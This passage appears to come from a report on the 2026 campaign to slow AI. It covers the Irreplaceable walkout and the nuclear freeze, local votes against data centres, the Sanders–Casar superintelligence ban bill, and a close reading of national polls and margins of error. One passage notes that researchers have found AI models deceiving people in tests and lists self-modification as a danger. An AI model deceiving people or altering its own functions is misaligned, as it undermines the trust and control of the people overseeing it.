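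The charge has some force for the last kind of fakery. A nurse or climate activist who joined because of data centres might have wanted to know that the organisation behind the day began at a centre concerned with extinction, though she might have come anyway. The money also affects how a politician should interpret the event. The fifty sites show that Irreplaceable had the staff and partners to arrange them, so attendance at each site is better evidence of public feeling, but almost nobody recorded it.

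The accusers also have organised interests behind them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Donald Trump call safety campaigners "doomers" and accuse them of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Irreplaceable could answer much of the criticism by publishing its donors' names and a short account of how it began.

### The comparison with the nuclear freeze

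Irreplaceable named its demand after the nuclear freeze movement. On its walkout page it says that experts called a nuclear freeze naive, that one million people filled Central Park in New York on 12 June 1982, and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink".

The movement began with a proposal that Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, wrote in 1980. She asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the new missiles and aircraft meant to carry them. Both would stop together, and each could check on the other.

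Estimates of the rally's size range from a little over half a million to a million, the figure people usually give. Either number makes it one of the largest demonstrations in American history. If the AI walkout drew 10,000 people, which is a generous guess, it was between a fiftieth and a hundredth of the size. Irreplaceable also writes "They walked out in 1982", but the Central Park rally was on a Saturday, 12 June, so people didn't have to leave work or school to attend.

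The two governments never adopted the freeze. Voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held referendums in the autumn of 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected it. Relations worsened in late 1983, when the United States began placing new missiles in western Europe and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks. The two countries did not agree to abolish a class of missiles until 1987, more than five years after the rally.

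Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed to that treaty. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a long history of campaigns against nuclear weapons, gives it much of the credit for pushing President Ronald Reagan towards negotiation. Others put more weight on Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons and on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted to cut military spending. Reagan had already proposed talks on long-range weapons in May 1982, a month before the rally, though by then the freeze campaign had been growing for two years and he had reason to respond to it. The movement probably made arms control more attractive to politicians. Irreplaceable's version, in which the rally made the superpowers retreat, leaves out the defeat in the Senate and the five years that followed.

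Under Forsberg's proposal, both superpowers would freeze at once, so opponents could not simply say that America would fall behind. Irreplaceable's proposal is open to that objection, because the national freeze that the protesters in Boston wanted would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Stop the AI Race's conditional pause is much closer to the 1982 idea, as is the Trump-Xi treaty that its marchers asked for in November. Verification was also easier in 1982, at least for missiles already in place, because satellites could photograph silos and submarines.

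The nuclear campaigners had spent two years on local organising before they filled Central Park. In March 1982 more than 150 town meetings in Vermont endorsed the freeze, and churches and peace groups were collecting signatures for it in many other states. So many people at the rally already belonged to a group that would meet again the following week. Irreplaceable held its national walkout first and has left most local organising for afterwards.

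## Opposition to data centres and the push for a federal pause

Unlike Irreplaceable, opponents of data centres started with their town councils, and on 3 November 2026 they won votes in about 40 American communities.

Data centres are easier for critics to contest than frontier models. A company can train a model on rented computers without planning permission and keep it secret until release. A data centre has a fixed location, and its developer needs land, a connection to the electricity grid and usually a vote by local officials, so residents know whom to lobby and when. When Jamil Davis of Black Voters Matter knocked on doors in northern Florida that autumn, people brought up utility bills and data centres "almost every time", according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

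Electricity bills can rise because a utility may have to build power lines and generators for a data centre and recover part of the cost from its other customers. Suppose the new equipment costs $100 million a year and the data centre pays 70% of it. If the utility spreads the remaining $30 million over 500,000 households, each pays $60 more a year. Data centres that cool their computers by evaporating water use much more of it than those that circulate the same water in a closed loop.

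Mother Jones traces much of the national opposition to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site and the lack of public oversight. They wanted a say in whether companies could build such sites near them.

### A 280-megawatt campus in Harwood

In 2025 the developer Applied Digital proposed Polaris Forge 2, a $3 billion AI campus on the edge of Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people. At full power the campus would draw 280 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 230,000 American homes use. Residents heard of the plan about three weeks before the city council approved it in September 2025 over their strong objections, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026), which draws on reporting by Fortune. Construction began the same month. By March 2026 Applied Digital had leased 200 megawatts to a tenant for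 15 years, in a deal worth about $5 billion, and had closed $2.15 billion in financing.

A residents' group, Voices of Harwood, drafted an amendment to the town's charter that would require independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. In August the group collected 91 signatures in three days, more than the 40 it needed. Its organiser, the software developer Michael Swartz, said the ballot wording differed significantly from what the group had submitted.

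The mayor, Blake Hankey, opposed the measure. He has said the campus will bring in $1.65 million in taxes by 2028, or about $1,750 per resident. A councilman worried that Applied Digital might remove the project from the town's boundaries and that the town would lose that money. The regional chamber of commerce put the measure's added cost to taxpayers at between $300,000 and $544,000, and warned that yearly tax bills would go up by thousands of dollars because the town would lose projects. Swartz's side said it was concerned about the process and argued that people deserved a say in projects of this size.

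The measure lost 325 to 105, according to unofficial results. Only 14 more people voted for it than had signed the petition. By then builders had been working for more than a year and the town was expecting the tax revenue, so the result doesn't show how Harwood would have voted before the council's approval.

### The other ballot measures

Harwood was the industry's only win that day. After all the results were in, National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41 local measures in ten states, and voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The website Data Centers on the Ballot listed 45 measures, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites a Ballotpedia count of at least 50 for the whole year, with 46 of the 47 decided measures going against development. The trackers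 may define a data-centre measure differently, since some measures, like Harwood's, cover any large industrial project.

Mother Jones exaggerates when it says that voters everywhere else either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) found at least six outright bans. Many of the other measures are narrower. Some apply for only 180 days, and the most common kind caps the electricity a site can draw, typically at 25 megawatts. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

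The margins were often large. In Ohio, bans won 76% of the vote in Urbana and 77% in Hubbard. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% voted for restrictions. But these towns probably don't represent their states. Citizens started more than half of the measures, and they were most likely to do so where they already had support. An Ohio Northern University poll in October found that 55% of adults in Ohio opposed a data centre in their community, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). That is more than 20 percentage points below the votes in Urbana and Hubbard.

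The new limits may also come too late for many projects. State laws often give a developer "vested rights", which let it finish a project under the rules in force when officials approved it. In an article for developers and their lenders, National Law Review reports that approved sites are becoming more valuable because new competitors will find it harder to build.

### How many projects opponents have delayed

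Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* gives the most recent US count, with more than 300 local bans but only three delayed developments. Those three have a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, compared with the 38 gigawatts that companies expect to bring online by 2027.

Tom's Hardware doesn't explain who made this count or what "delayed" includes, which could be anything from a permit that arrived a month late to a project that will never be built. The count also seems to cover only delays caused by bans, so it would leave out developers that withdrew after an angry hearing or never applied because they expected one. In the same article, Tom's Hardware reports that the largest sites planned for OpenAI and Anthropic face delays, though shortages of power or equipment could be responsible.

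The figure of three projects therefore probably understates the effect of local opposition. Using the 300 bans instead would be misleading, because a town can ban data centres even when no developer wants to build there.

### Candidates and campaign money

Data centres were also an issue in statewide races. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling Republican Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers". Brown won 50% to 45.1%. Gina Hinojosa, who had called for an immediate moratorium on data centres, unseated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas. Abdul El-Sayed, another outspoken critic of data centres, won a Senate seat in Michigan.

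Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, cautioned against assuming a simple link between data centres and these results. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress that night. Brown might therefore have won without the data centre issue. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two subjects and did not distinguish voters who wanted more data centres from those who wanted none.

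Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who support AI, more than any individual donor had spent in one election. He had many other reasons to back Republicans, so the whole sum can't be counted as spending on AI policy. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents of data centres by about 100 to 1. The group is not neutral, but if its figure is roughly right, the companies and their allies achieved very little in the local votes with that money.

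AI companies and their investors also funded their own political committees. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Both figures date from early in the campaign and are not totals of what each side had spent by election day. The New Republic reports that AI firms put millions of dollars into Ohio races on behalf of both parties.

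### From a building moratorium to a ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders tried to stop data centre construction nationwide before he proposed stopping the training of models. On 25 March 2026 he introduced S. 4214, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was expected to introduce a companion bill in the House, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*.

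Much of the argument for the bill came from safety campaigners. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the 2023 pause letter at length, then the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The bill would also have restricted exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections, which would have made it harder for companies to build data centres abroad instead.

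In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause work on AI models rather than data centres. Axios called the pause a "renewed demand". This bill and the data centre bill have the same lead Senate sponsor, and both would stop work until the government has made rules, but neither covers the work that the other would halt.

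| | Moratorium bill, March | Superintelligence bill, September |
|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Training, modifying and releasing new advanced models |
| What could continue | Training in existing data centres | Building data centres |
| What would end the halt | Safety legislation from Congress | A fully staffed department with safety rules |
| Permanent ban | None | Superintelligence |

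### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however it compares with people at other tasks. The second definition, like the one in Alex Sobel's British bill, depends on a system's possible effects.

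The first definition became narrower during September. In their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar proposed banning any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. That would have covered human-level AI, which Stop AI also wants to ban. The version they introduced would permit a system that equalled people at everything, unless it was dangerous in one of the ways the bill lists.

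Those dangers include what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The rule on deception could be the hardest to apply, because researchers have found existing models misleading people in tests, and officials would have to decide how much deception makes a model illegal.

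The temporary pause would cover systems that took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, the same threshold as in PauseAI's proposal. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach it in about 29 days. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems during the pause, or deploy any they had not yet released. Read literally, this rule would also stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous flaw.

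The pause would start at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. This would give a president a good deal of control over its length. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or, if opposed to the law, shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

Afterwards, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

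People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Under what Sanders and Casar call a "corporate death penalty", companies could lose their authorisation to operate, along with intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation.

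Some AI company employees support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). But the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for a verifiable deal with China, did not endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

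Other critics oppose a domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill requires the new department to work with the State Department towards one, but the pause would take effect without it. Casar replied that no other industry sets its own limits according to how much risk it is willing to take. This is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address the worry that China would get ahead during a US pause.

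Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. Both were still in committee in November. After the elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, called for a pause and a ban to be at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". The bills expire when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. A Democratic majority could give the new bills hearings and perhaps a vote. President Trump could still veto the legislation, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

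### Does blocking data centres slow AI?

Frontier AI companies need enormous amounts of computing power, so fewer data centres could slow their progress. The evidence so far suggests the effect would be small. If companies added 38 gigawatts at a steady pace over two years, losing 2.3 gigawatts altogether would set them back by about six weeks of growth.

Local opposition struggles to reduce construction partly because developers need only a few willing towns. Suppose 100 towns have suitable land and power, and developers want 20 of them. If 75 towns refuse, developers can still find all the sites they want. If 85 refuse, only 15 sites remain, and construction falls by a quarter. Opposition could therefore have little effect on total construction for years and then a large one. Until then, it mostly moves construction to places like Harwood, which Applied Digital chose for its cool climate,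 access to energy and "pro-business landscape". Some construction could also move abroad, where Sanders and Casar would have no control over it.

Two days after the November vote, the Nasdaq, a stock index dominated by technology companies, was down more than 5% by midday. Freedom Bunker attributes much of investors' worry to possible moratoriums under the Democrats, but also mentions a report that Microsoft was winding down a deal to rent computing capacity from Oracle. If lenders demand higher returns because a town might vote a project down, data centres will become more expensive even in places that want them.

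The power caps alone are too loose to restrain training. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would draw about 14 megawatts, including cooling, so a site under a 25-megawatt cap could host a training run large enough to fall under the Sanders–Casar pause. A run ten times larger would take nearly ten months there, a serious handicap for a company at the frontier. But companies can spread work over several sites. OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for projects of 20 to 30 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware. Such sites can run existing models for customers, which would free larger sites for training.

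A shortage of computing power would not necessarily slow the most dangerous work, either. A company could raise its prices or turn customers away and keep training its next model. The companies with the most capacity, which worry safety campaigners most, would also gain an advantage over newcomers.

Campaigners may gain more from the people who oppose data centres than from the delays. An August Heatmap survey found that 75% of the public opposed a data centre in their community, and most Republicans share that view. Some groups have already extended their campaigns to superintelligence. *Congress*, a petition for the Sanders–Casar bill by Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that also took part in October's walkout, opens by arguing that top AI scientists see a greater than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The petition shows that the group's staff have connected the two issues,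 though its members may still care mainly about water and pollution.

Landes argues that treating the local votes as support for a ban on superintelligence misrepresents both. Voters were mainly worried about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, and companies can address all of these without changing how they train models. Trump has already asked technology companies to pledge to pay for their own power. National Law Review advises developers to finance their own infrastructure and negotiate community benefits. These offers had not won over most voters by November, though better offers might persuade them.

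The new Congress will test whether politicians who campaigned against data centres will also vote to restrict AI development. Brown's advertisements blamed Husted for the number of data centres in Ohio. Brown could satisfy voters who share that concern by making the companies pay higher electricity rates, a much smaller step than voting to stop OpenAI from training its next model.

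## Two national polls from September 2026

The local votes on data centres showed how people in about 40 communities felt about construction near them. Two national polls from September 2026 give more direct evidence of whether Americans want AI development itself to slow down. The broadcaster CBS News and the polling firm YouGov interviewed people from 16 to 18 September, and AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed people from 24 to 28 September.

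Most Americans want AI development to slow down and very few want it to stop completely, but most also want the United States to develop AI faster than China does, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI is developing too quickly. In the same poll, about 8 in 10 said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to an Associated Press story carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

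| | CBS News/YouGov | AP-NORC |
|---|---|---|
| Adults interviewed | 2,051 | 2,140 |
| Where they came from | a panel that people sign up for | a panel recruited at random |
| Reported margin of error | ±2.5 points | ±2.9 points |
| Pace of AI | most want it slower, very few want it stopped | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| China | most want the US to develop AI faster | slightly under half call competing with China extremely or very important |
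| Government's role | more restriction than promotion | about 8 in 10 call human control extremely or very important |

In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. YouGov (2026) had found a smaller gap at the start of June, 71% to 66%. Republicans may have moved towards President Trump's position over the summer, as he dismissed calls for a slowdown. But the two pollsters recruit respondents differently, so the comparison can't establish that opinions changed.

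The age pattern is less consistent across polls. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70% of people under 30 held this view in the AP-NORC poll, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. A Fox News poll in December 2025 also found younger voters more cautious. In May, however, a YouGov poll found that people aged 65 and over were the most concerned, with 79% saying AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Student organisers should therefore be careful about claiming that their generation is the most worried about the pace of AI.

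### What the margin of error covers

A margin of error describes how far a poll's result could differ from the true figure because the pollster happened to interview some people and not others. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, pollsters usually calculate it as

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *n* is the number of people interviewed and *p* is the share who gave a particular answer. The margin is widest when *p* is 50%, so pollsters quote that value. For 2,051 people it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25/2,051), or about ±2.2 points. If a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the results would fall within that distance of the truth.

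CBS News reports ±2.5 because its sample doesn't match the population exactly. If a poll reaches too few people without a degree, for example, the pollster gives each of them a larger weight, so that they count more than once in the totals. This corrects the balance but makes the result depend more heavily on a few people. The statistician Leslie Kish showed that a weighted poll is about as precise as a simple random sample whose size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 50 people in a poll of 100 count once and the other 50 count three times, the weights add up to 200 and their squares to 500, so the equivalent sample is 200²/500, or 80 people.

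A reader can work backwards from a published margin in the same way. A simple random sample with a margin of ±2.5 has (0.98/0.025)² people, or about 1,500, so weighting reduced the precision of CBS News's sample by roughly a quarter. In May, CBS News interviewed 13 more people but reported a larger margin of ±2.7 (CBS News, 2026), so the number of interviews alone doesn't determine the margin.

Campaign groups' polls vary even more in how they calculate margins of error. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned a poll of 1,007 likely voters in June. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives a margin of ±4.2 points, which accounts for weighting by education, past vote, other traits and whether people passed attention checks. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 people for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), gives ±2.2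 points, which is the margin for a simple random sample, although Bryson Gillette also weighted its results.

| Poll | People interviewed | Margin if simple random | Margin reported | Equivalent simple random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News, September 2026 | 2,051 | ±2.2 | ±2.5 | about 1,540 |
| CBS News, May 2026 | 2,064 | ±2.2 | ±2.7 | about 1,320 |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 | ±2.1 | ±2.9 | about 1,140 |
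| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 | about 540 |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | about 2,000 |

The FLI poll has the smallest margin of error of the five, and AP-NORC's has one of the larger ones, mainly because FLI's margin leaves out the effect of weighting. AP-NORC also recruits its panel at random, so the margin-of-error formula fits its method better than it fits YouGov's. YouGov (2026) describes its panel as "opt-in", and its members, like the volunteers in the California State University survey, may differ from other people in ways that weighting does not correct and the margin does not reflect.

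A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives the poll's margin of error as ±3 points. If the August margin was the same, the margin on the change is √(3² + 3²), or about ±4.2 points, so chance alone could account for the three-point rise.

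### Slower, but ahead of China

A person can consistently want AI to slow down and want the United States to stay ahead of China, because staying ahead depends on which country leads, not on how fast AI improves. Both can happen if China slows down at least as much, and in November Stop the AI Race's marchers requested a treaty aimed at such an outcome. If China did not slow down, people who hold both views would have to give one up. The polls asked about the two views separately, so they don't show which one people would give up.

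The two majorities may also consist partly of different people. CBS News found that a majority favored developing AI faster than China, and AP-NORC found that 64% think AI is moving too fast. If the CBS majority were 60% and both results applied to the same public, at least 24% would hold both views, because the two shares add up to 124%, and as many as 60% could. Separate totals for each question therefore can't show whether a majority holds both views.

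Winning the race also matters less to people than politicians often suggest. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of Americans conducted from 22 to 28 June, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. The 43% figure is close to AP-NORC's finding of slightly under half for competing with China. CBS News's majority probably includes many people who would like their country to be ahead but do not think it matters very much.

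People who think AI is developing too fast might also want different remedies, such as having Congress test new models or having employers retrain staff before replacing them. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press about the poll, was most afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks.

Almost everyone can support keeping AI under human control, so the 8 in 10 who call it important may include people who disagree about whether it is possible. A company that promises to monitor its agents claims to be keeping AI under control already, while Stop AI would argue that nobody can control AI once it is smarter than people.

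### How much the wording matters

The Reuters/Ipsos poll in September asked whether it was more important to develop AI "safely and responsibly" or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Respondents chose safety by 73% to 23%. In the Fox News poll, about 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid progress that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China.

In March, the pollster Scott Rasmussen used a question that stated a possible downside of caution more explicitly. He asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict regulations that might let a country like China become the world leader. Napolitan News Service (2026) reports that 43% thought limited regulation was riskier, 33% thought strict regulation was, and 23% were not sure. The 43% who chose the more cautious answer were 30 points below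 the share who did so in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, a difference ten times that poll's reported margin of error.

The option to answer "not sure" explains part of the gap. Excluding undecided respondents, 57% gave the cautious answer in Rasmussen's poll and 76% did in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which still leaves a gap of 19 points. Some of the remaining gap may reflect the summer's news about AI agents, or the difference between registered voters and all adults. But the wording probably mattered too, because hardly anyone opposes safe and responsible development, while many people object to strict government regulation of almost anything.

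A 2025 Axios Harris poll also offered a loaded choice. According to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% thought companies should get AI right even if it meant slower progress, while 23% preferred rapid progress with possible mistakes. Few people would choose faster work with more mistakes from any manufacturer, so the result is weak evidence of how much progress people would give up for greater safety.

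Leaving out a "not sure" option can also make opinion look more or less steady than it is. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put that share at 63% in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, leaving almost no room for undecided people. The two headline figures are consistent with either a fall in concern or no change. If Pew's undecided respondents had split like everyone else, 75% would have said AI was advancing too quickly in February, and concern would have fallen since. If they had all chosen "about right" or "too slowly", concern would have stayed about the same.

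Pollsters can measure the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. The groups should be alike in other respects, so any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the wording. The General Social Survey, a long-running American study, has done this for decades with "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", two phrases that describe much the same spending. In the mid-1980s, about a quarter of people asked about "welfare" thought the government spent too little on it, compared with more than 60% of those asked about "assistance to the poor".

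America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, ran a similar test on AI but without random groups. In an older poll, it asked people whether they wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, then asked them again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support rose by 14 points, but only to 33%. The argument about China probably caused much of the increase, but people who answer the same question twice can also guess which answer the pollster wants. Showing the argument to only a random half of the sample would have avoided this problem. With 1,000 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap above about four points, so a real 14-point effect would be easy to detect.

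News reports can change the wording again. Pointer writes that 70% of people under 30 think the technology "should be slowed", but the AP-NORC figure is the share who think it is developing too fast. She also writes that about half of respondents believe the government's support for AI is about promoting innovation. According to the Associated Press, about half said promoting innovation was highly important, which is an opinion about what the government should do, not about its motives.

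### Polls that campaigns pay for

Campaigners have used polls since the first months of the movement. In April 2023, YouGov found that almost 70% of people supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, according to Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023). That August, the AI Policy Institute hired YouGov to survey 1,001 voters and reported that 72% wanted AI to slow down and 8% wanted it to speed up. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* presented these figures as a clear message to politicians.

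A campaign chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publicise. FLI released its 2025 poll around the time of its *Statement on Superintelligence* and announced that 64% of adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The 64% combines two answers, and only the second amounts to Stop AI's permanent ban. The first could appeal to people who want every powerful model to pass safety tests, as new medicines do, and even to an AI executive who agrees that nobody should build an uncontrollable machine. The figure supports the Statement's wording, which has the same condition, but it does not show that 64% want companies to stop their current work.

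Opponents of a slowdown can also choose questions that favor their side. America's New Majority Project reported that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. Opponents of a treaty can cite this figure, but the reported question was about trust, and the draft treaties rely on inspection because governments don't trust one another. A pollster could have asked whether people would support an agreement that inspectors enforced.

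Although the sponsor had an interest in the result, independent pollsters have since found similar majorities for caution. In a survey of 1,330 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) also found a majority for stricter rules when voters were told that the lead might pass to China. The contrast with Rasmussen's 43% suggests that support for regulation is broad but its size depends heavily on how pollsters describe the drawbacks.

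### Whether most people want a pause

Campaigners can accurately say that most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and can also cite the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 55% thought slowing it down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. The remaining third gave no opinion. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation in an October Reuters/Ipsos poll.

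None of these answers amounts to support for PauseAI's proposed pause, which could become permanent. CBS News found that very few people want to stop AI completely, which is evidence against majority support for a permanent ban on AI development. It is weaker evidence against majority support for a temporary pause, because someone who favours a one-year halt might reasonably describe it as slowing AI down.

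Pollsters asking directly about a pause have found less support when they made it easier not to take a side. In spring 2023, soon after YouGov found almost 70% in favour, the research group Rethink Priorities offered a neutral option, which 20% chose. It estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it.

A poll testing support for the Sanders–Casar bill should describe what the bill would do. It could ask whether the government should order companies to stop training their most powerful new models until a new department has written safety rules. The pollster could also tell a random half of respondents that Chinese companies might continue. If support held up in both groups, the bill's sponsors could claim a majority with some confidence. If it collapsed among those told about China, campaigners would know they needed to win people over to a treaty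 rather than a national pause.

### The pattern in other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of Americans were more concerned, as were roughly half of Italians and Australians. The median across the 25 countries was 34%, and the figure for South Korea was 16%. In most countries, people who were equally concerned and excited outnumbered those who were mainly excited, so the countries differed mainly in how concerned people were.

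This question was about everyday use, not the pace of frontier development, so a South Korean who is relaxed about chatbots might still want limits on superintelligence. Pew also did not survey China, the country whose cooperation a treaty most needs. Still, the results suggest that campaigners for a worldwide agreement can't assume that people in Seoul share the attitudes they find in London or San Francisco.

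### How much AI matters to voters

Questions about whether AI is a threat are a poor guide to how much the issue matters to voters. In October's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 60% saw illegal immigration as one. Yet immigration has helped decide American elections for years, and AI was barely an issue in them before 2026.

AP-NORC's question about priorities has a similar limitation. People could call human control, jobs, economic growth and the environment all very important without having to choose among them. NBC's exit poll in November also let voters call several issues a major factor.

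To measure salience, a pollster has to ask people to choose between issues. For Puck's *April 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 likely voters chose the single biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16, shown in random order so that no issue gained from being at the top. They then chose the second biggest, which can reveal an issue that many people care about but few put first. None of the majorities for slowing AI comes from a question like this, and a voter who thinks AI is developing too fast could easily rank it below prices, health care and several other issues.

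Small changes in such a ranking are hard to detect. Suppose 3% of Puck's voters named AI as the biggest issue in one month and 5% did so a few months later, a rise from about 30 people to 51. That would only just count as evidence of a trend, though a campaigner might announce that concern had grown by two-thirds. With Puck's weighting, chance alone could produce a change of up to about 1.9 points.

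Even 3% of voters can matter in an election. In a district with 100,000 voters, 64,000 might think AI is developing too fast without changing their vote over it. But if 3,000 switched from one main candidate to the other because of AI, the margin would move by 6,000 votes. Politicians have more reason to listen to those 3,000 than to the rest of the 64,000, and campaigners can reach them through a petition or a local group.

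Worry about jobs seems more likely than fear of extinction to produce such voters. When asked to choose, voters worry more about AI disrupting the economy than about it escaping human control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*. In CBS News's May poll, 65% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 18% expected it to increase them.

Neither party yet has an advantage on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Trump's approval on AI was 31%. A party could gain from taking up the subject, but only if voters cared enough about it to notice.

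Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in less than a year. The fear of catastrophe has changed much less. In May 2023, the month of the first PauseAI protests, 61% of adults told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten the future of civilisation. In October 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and more than three years of protests, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, about the same as in August 2025. The 2023 poll worded the question differently and covered all adults, but there is no sign that the campaigns or the summer's incidents persuaded large numbers of people. Most were already worried before they heard of either. By September, 69% were following the news that AI companies themselves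 wanted to slow down.

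## News coverage of AI danger, July to October 2026

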